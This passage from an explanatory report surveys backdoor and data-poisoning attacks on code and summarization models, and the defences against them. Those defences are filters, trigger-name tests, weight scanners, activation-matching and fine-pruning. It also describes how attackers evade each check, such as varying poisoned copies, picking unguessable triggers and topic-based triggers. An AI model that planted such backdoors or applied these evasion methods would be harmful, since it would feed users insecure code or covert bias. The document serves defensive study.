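The researchers did not run the duplicate filters, so the two rows on duplicates are inferred from how they built the files. They made 16 identical copies of each file for SIMPLE and COVERT, while TrojanPuzzle's copies differ in the substituted word. Removing near-duplicates is still worth doing, but Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the copies less alike. An attacker could also start from more than ten files.

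Static analysis may work less well in practice than the table suggests. The Semgrep rule that caught every SIMPLE file in the cross-site scripting test was written for that specific flaw. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tried Semgrep with a broad set of security rules on 1,200 training samples, 60 of which contained unconcealed insecure code. Semgrep found 35 of the 60 and also flagged 80 harmless samples. Many of the samples dealt with security-sensitive tasks, so an ordinary corpus might produce fewer false alarms. But at the same miss rate, a filter would leave about 67 of 160 files, and nobody knows whether SIMPLE would work with that many.

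Improta also tested two methods that use a trained model's internal activity to find poisoned samples. Spectral signatures looks for outliers, and activation clustering sorts the samples into groups. Their best scores were 0.34 and 0.40, compared with 0.70 for Semgrep, where 1 means that a method finds every poisoned sample without false alarms. All three scores came from a set with 20% poison, a hundred times the share in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) also found spectral signatures ineffective when the share of poison was extremely low.

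A defender who knows the payload can search the text for the parts that TrojanPuzzle leaves visible, and Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, consider the attack still detectable by code structure. Without knowing which flaw the attacker chose, the defender has to search for many.

Deleting comments and docstrings is the only filter in the table that stops both docstring attacks without knowledge of the payload. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, identify vulnerability to this filter as a weakness of both attacks. But the filter also removes text that explains what code does, which helps the model turn a written request into a program. Less drastic options would be to delete only docstrings that contain long stretches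 of working code, or to run static analysis on the contents of docstrings. Static analysis would subject COVERT to the same rules as SIMPLE, but TrojanPuzzle's altered payload could still evade a rule that expects the missing word.

### The reviewers' concerns and later attacks

The symposium's reviewers accepted the paper as a step towards more practical attacks and published two concerns with it. One was that TrojanPuzzle does not work for arbitrary vulnerabilities. The reviewers had asked for an example of improper input validation, a failure to check data before using it, and had not received one. Aghakhani and colleagues agreed that the attack isn't universal, because the missing part has to come from the surrounding code. But they said they had left out the example because they had used only prompts from real repositories and could not find a suitable one, though an attacker could invent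 one.

The other concern was that the attack's low success rate made it less practical. The researchers accepted this too, but replied that they had demonstrated a new kind of attack, which others would probably strengthen.

Later attacks were stronger but used other methods. In 2024, Yan, Wang and colleagues reported better results than earlier attacks, using insecure code that static-analysis tools failed to detect. Their payload is in the code itself, so deleting docstrings does not remove it.

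*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the formatting style of the developer's code as the trigger. The rate of insecure suggestions reached 95% for improper input validation, the weakness the reviewers had asked about. On prompts from real repositories the rate was 90.9%, compared with 3.4% for the original model. It was much lower for SQL injection, at 35.3%. These figures count a single suggestion per prompt, so they are more striking than an attack@10 of the same size.

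However, Tran and colleagues assume an attacker with far more control. Their attacker fine-tunes the model on 13,638 to 32,706 purpose-built examples for each weakness, then publishes it for others to download. The victim never handles the poisoned training files, so filtering the victim's own data cannot remove them.

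## Checking a pretrained model or training set made by someone else

Someone who downloads a finished model, such as one published by the attacker Tran and colleagues describe, has to judge it by its weights and outputs.

### What survives the user's own training

A user might fine-tune a model on clean data, hoping to remove a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how much spin carries over to a victim's model through each of their three routes. They used BART and the XSum dataset, with positive sentiment as the meta-task.

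To test a poisoned training set, they added 79,960 summaries written by a spun model to the 204,045 clean XSum examples. Poisoned examples made up 28% of the set, a far larger share than in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. To test a spun pretrained model, they spun BART on a different collection of news articles, then fine-tuned it on clean XSum. To test a finished spun summarizer, they trained it further on clean XSum.

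| Model | Positive summaries with trigger | Gain over clean model | ROUGE-1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.2% | – | 41.7 |
| Spun directly | 65.3% | 24.1 points | 40.2 |
| Trained on poisoned data | 53.7% | 12.5 points | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuned from a spun pretrained model | 47.6% | 6.4 points | 38.1 |
| Fine-tuned from a spun task-specific model | 44.8% | 3.6 points | 41.4 |

Further training on clean data removed about 85% of the spin from the task-specific model. But that training covered roughly 200,000 examples, about one pass through XSum. A company with a few thousand in-house documents would train much less. The spun pretrained model lost the most quality, but only on articles with the trigger. Its ROUGE-1 on other articles was 41.8, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

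Later backdoors have survived much better. Hu and colleagues planted one in a pretraining corpus, and it persisted through three successive kinds of clean training. When they cut the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, the agent still ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts, though they tried this only once. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule connecting trigger and payload in ordinary prose instead of showing an agent following it, which also made them harder to filter out.

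In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues built models that appear harmless until the user fine-tunes them on ordinary data, which activates a backdoor. Users should therefore test a model again after fine-tuning it.

### Bias that passes from one model to another

Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student's developer may never see the teacher's weights or training data.

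In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bias can pass to the student this way. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher on 10,000 examples, including 25 product-review summaries that recommended an invented shop called Gibble. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries, and a 2-billion-parameter student trained on its answers did so in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned the shop in other tasks, so the review-summary task served as the trigger.

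The results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, so this increase could be due to chance. But the student also exceeded the teacher in three other pairings, once by 19 points.

In a second version, the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher inserted the advertisement 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. This is a general bias rather than a backdoor because it has no particular trigger. Even so, a developer who finds little wrong with the teacher still has to test the student.

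Ordinary quality checks did not reveal the bias. The poisoned and clean models had similar accuracy on five MMLU subjects. Filtering the training examples by perplexity would have kept the poison, because such filters remove text with high perplexity, and the biased answers averaged 7.8 while the clean ones averaged 14.1. A 32-billion-parameter model asked to rate each example for bias scored the poisoned ones no differently from the clean ones.

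Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending other products in a review summary, and having a model flag examples that break the rules. They did not test this. A reviewer would still have to anticipate the kind of bias, though not which shop it involves.

### Malware in the file and behaviour in the weights

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. As Microsoft explains, malware hidden in a model file can run as soon as the user loads the model. Malware scanners look for this kind of attack.

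A scan for malicious code can miss the backdoor in a spun model, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the weights that produce the attacker's output when the trigger appears. A digital signature confirms who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the model like any other. Both checks are still worth making, because they take little effort and protect against malware and tampered downloads.

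The US standards institute NIST covers a wider range of attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), including supply-chain attacks on generative AI. The OECD notes that the report describes defences against each category of attack and the limits of those defences.

### Inserting candidate names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a test for spun models that needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a model behind a web service. The tester doesn't have to know which slant the attacker wanted, but does need a list of names that the attacker might have chosen as triggers. The test has four steps:

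1. Insert one name into every text in a test set, and run the model on the texts with and without it.
2. Use a separate model to convert each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors for each text, and average the distances over all the texts. Call this average x.
4. Repeat for every name on the list, and look for names with an unusually large x.

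Any inserted name will change the outputs a little, but a trigger should change them much more. The score for each name is

score = (x − M) / (1.4826 · MAD)

where M is the median of x over all the names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the differences |x − M|. A single extreme name hardly affects either median, so the trigger cannot hide itself by distorting the comparison. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The test flags any name that scores above 2.24.

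As an invented example, suppose the median distance is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 0.02 = 0.02965. A name with an average distance of 0.20 scores (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.02965 = 3.37, and the test flags it. A name with an average distance of 0.15 scores (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.02965 = 1.69 and passes.

The evidence for the test is limited. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried it on three spun summarizers with different meta-tasks but the same trigger, "Twitter", and a list of 40 large companies. The test identified the trigger and the spun models. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because its meaning is close to that of "Twitter". This can help a tester, since a name similar to the trigger may be enough to raise suspicion. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger produced harmful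 answers in other backdoored language models.

"Twitter" was also an easy case because it was among the strongest of the 15 triggers tested with positive sentiment. A weak trigger such as "David Attenborough", or the little spin that survived in the fine-tuned task-specific model, would change the outputs less and might stay below the threshold.

A longer list of names covers more possible triggers but also produces more false alarms. If the scores of harmless names followed a normal distribution, about one in 80 would exceed 2.24 by chance. A list of 1,000 names would produce 12 or 13 false alarms, so a flagged name is a reason to read the outputs rather than proof of a backdoor. A longer list also requires generating more summaries. Testing 40 names on all 11,332 XSum test articles takes more than 450,000.

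An attacker could try to avoid detection by training the model to keep its outputs close to normal when the trigger appears. The third part of the spinning loss already does this, but giving it more weight weakens the spin. In the setting that best preserved the summaries, with α at 0.99 and c at 1, only 40.8% of summaries with the trigger were positive, slightly fewer than for the clean model. The attacker could more simply choose a name the tester won't think of, such as an unannounced product. The test also doesn't apply directly to code models, where the trigger is a coding situation rather than a name.

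### Scanning the weights

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that tries to find the trigger without a list of candidates. It relies on three properties that the researchers observed in backdoored models:

- The models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Given only the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, they often reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
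- A trigger changes the model's internal behaviour. Attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if the payload is a fixed reply, the model becomes nearly certain of its next words.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner collects memorized text from the model, extracts suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model available only through a web service. It requires no further training. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

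*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small enough to be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models whose backdoors produced insecure code.

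Microsoft also says that backdoors producing open-ended insecure code are harder for the scanner to detect, because the output varies between prompts. Spun summaries vary even more, so the model's next-word probabilities would not suddenly concentrate in the same way. The scanner was designed for GPT-like models, which do not include BART.

Topic-based triggers may defeat the first step as well. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They drew 512 short samples from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have activated it. They tested only the sampling step, so the result doesn't show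 how the full scanner would perform, but a scanner can't rank a trigger that never appears in its samples.

Their own method starts from a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a broad collection of prompts and examines the prompts where the two models' internal activity differs most.

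One of the test models had a backdoor similar to model spinning. It favoured redistributive policies only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers stood out, although neither reliably activated the backdoor. A tester could have inferred much of the trigger from these two results.

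This method gives the tester only a ranking to investigate, and it helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related prompts. It also needs a suitable clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, the signal was much weaker than with a clean Qwen model. All their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately placed some test prompts close to the triggers.

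### Repairing a suspect model

Aghakhani and colleagues tested fine-pruning, a repair method that does not require knowing the trigger. It removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, because some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data to restore its normal performance.

They applied the repair to the small model with the path-traversal backdoor, using 10,000 clean Python files and removing 4% of the neurons they examined. They then repeated it with ten poisoned files among the 10,000, to simulate a defender who mistakes a few poisoned files for clean ones. The table shows attack@10 for each case.

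| | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 80% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Clean data, three epochs | 70% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Ten poisoned files, three epochs | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Clean data, ten epochs | 55% | 52.5% | 25% |
| Ten poisoned files, ten epochs | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |

Even in the best result, TrojanPuzzle's rate was twice the unpoisoned CodeGen model's 12.5%. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results after ten epochs. Ten poisoned files in the repair data cancelled the whole benefit after three epochs. After ten epochs, they no longer made a difference for TrojanPuzzle, but the other two attacks still succeeded 10 and 15 percentage points more often than after repair with clean data.

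The extra training may account for much of the drop, since ten epochs on the original poisoned set, with no neurons removed, had already lowered TrojanPuzzle's rate to 17.5%. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so they don't separate the effect of pruning from that of training. Each rate was also measured on only 40 prompts from a single type of weakness.

The repair slightly reduced the model's general ability. The share of HumanEval problems solved within 50 attempts fell by 1.25 points on average and by 3.38 points for the TrojanPuzzle model. Das and colleagues found much larger losses when they used CROW to repair biased chat models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialized method, as better at removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown, but only in the models tested.

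A user who has good reason to suspect a model should therefore replace it if a comparable model from a more trustworthy source exists. Repair makes more sense when there is no substitute, but the user should still treat the repaired model as suspect. Removing suspicious files from a training set does not fix a model already trained on them. The developer has to retrain from a version saved before that training.

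### Checking generated code before using it

For a code model, a developer can run static analysis on the suggestions before accepting them. This works however the attacker planted the backdoor, even if the developer never saw the training files. It also removes TrojanPuzzle's main advantage, which is that the training files don't contain the hidden word. The model's suggestion contains the complete payload in ordinary code, so the Semgrep rule for the cross-site scripting payload can find it.

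Static analysis still misses flaws that its rules don't cover, including the disguised payloads that Yan, Wang and colleagues developed in 2024. Other lines are dangerous only in certain programs. One of Chaudhari and colleagues' payloads set up a random-number generator in a way meant to make generated passwords predictable, and the student model produced it in 88.5% of its answers to password-related requests. The same line is harmless in a program that shuffles a playlist, so a rule that banned it everywhere would raise many false alarms.

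A payload also doesn't have to be a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over its competitors'. The code would be correct and secure, so static analysis would not flag it.

A list of approved libraries would catch some of these cases. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a model to import `bs5`, their stand-in for an outdated or unverified library, instead of the usual `bs4`, and the student model did so in 77% of its answers. They propose using such a list to screen training data, and a developer could also use it to check generated code. The list would block `bs5`, but it wouldn't detect a preference for one approved cloud provider over another. A developer could detect that by collecting the model's suggestions for many similar tasks and checking whether it recommends any provider more often than an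 independently trained model does.
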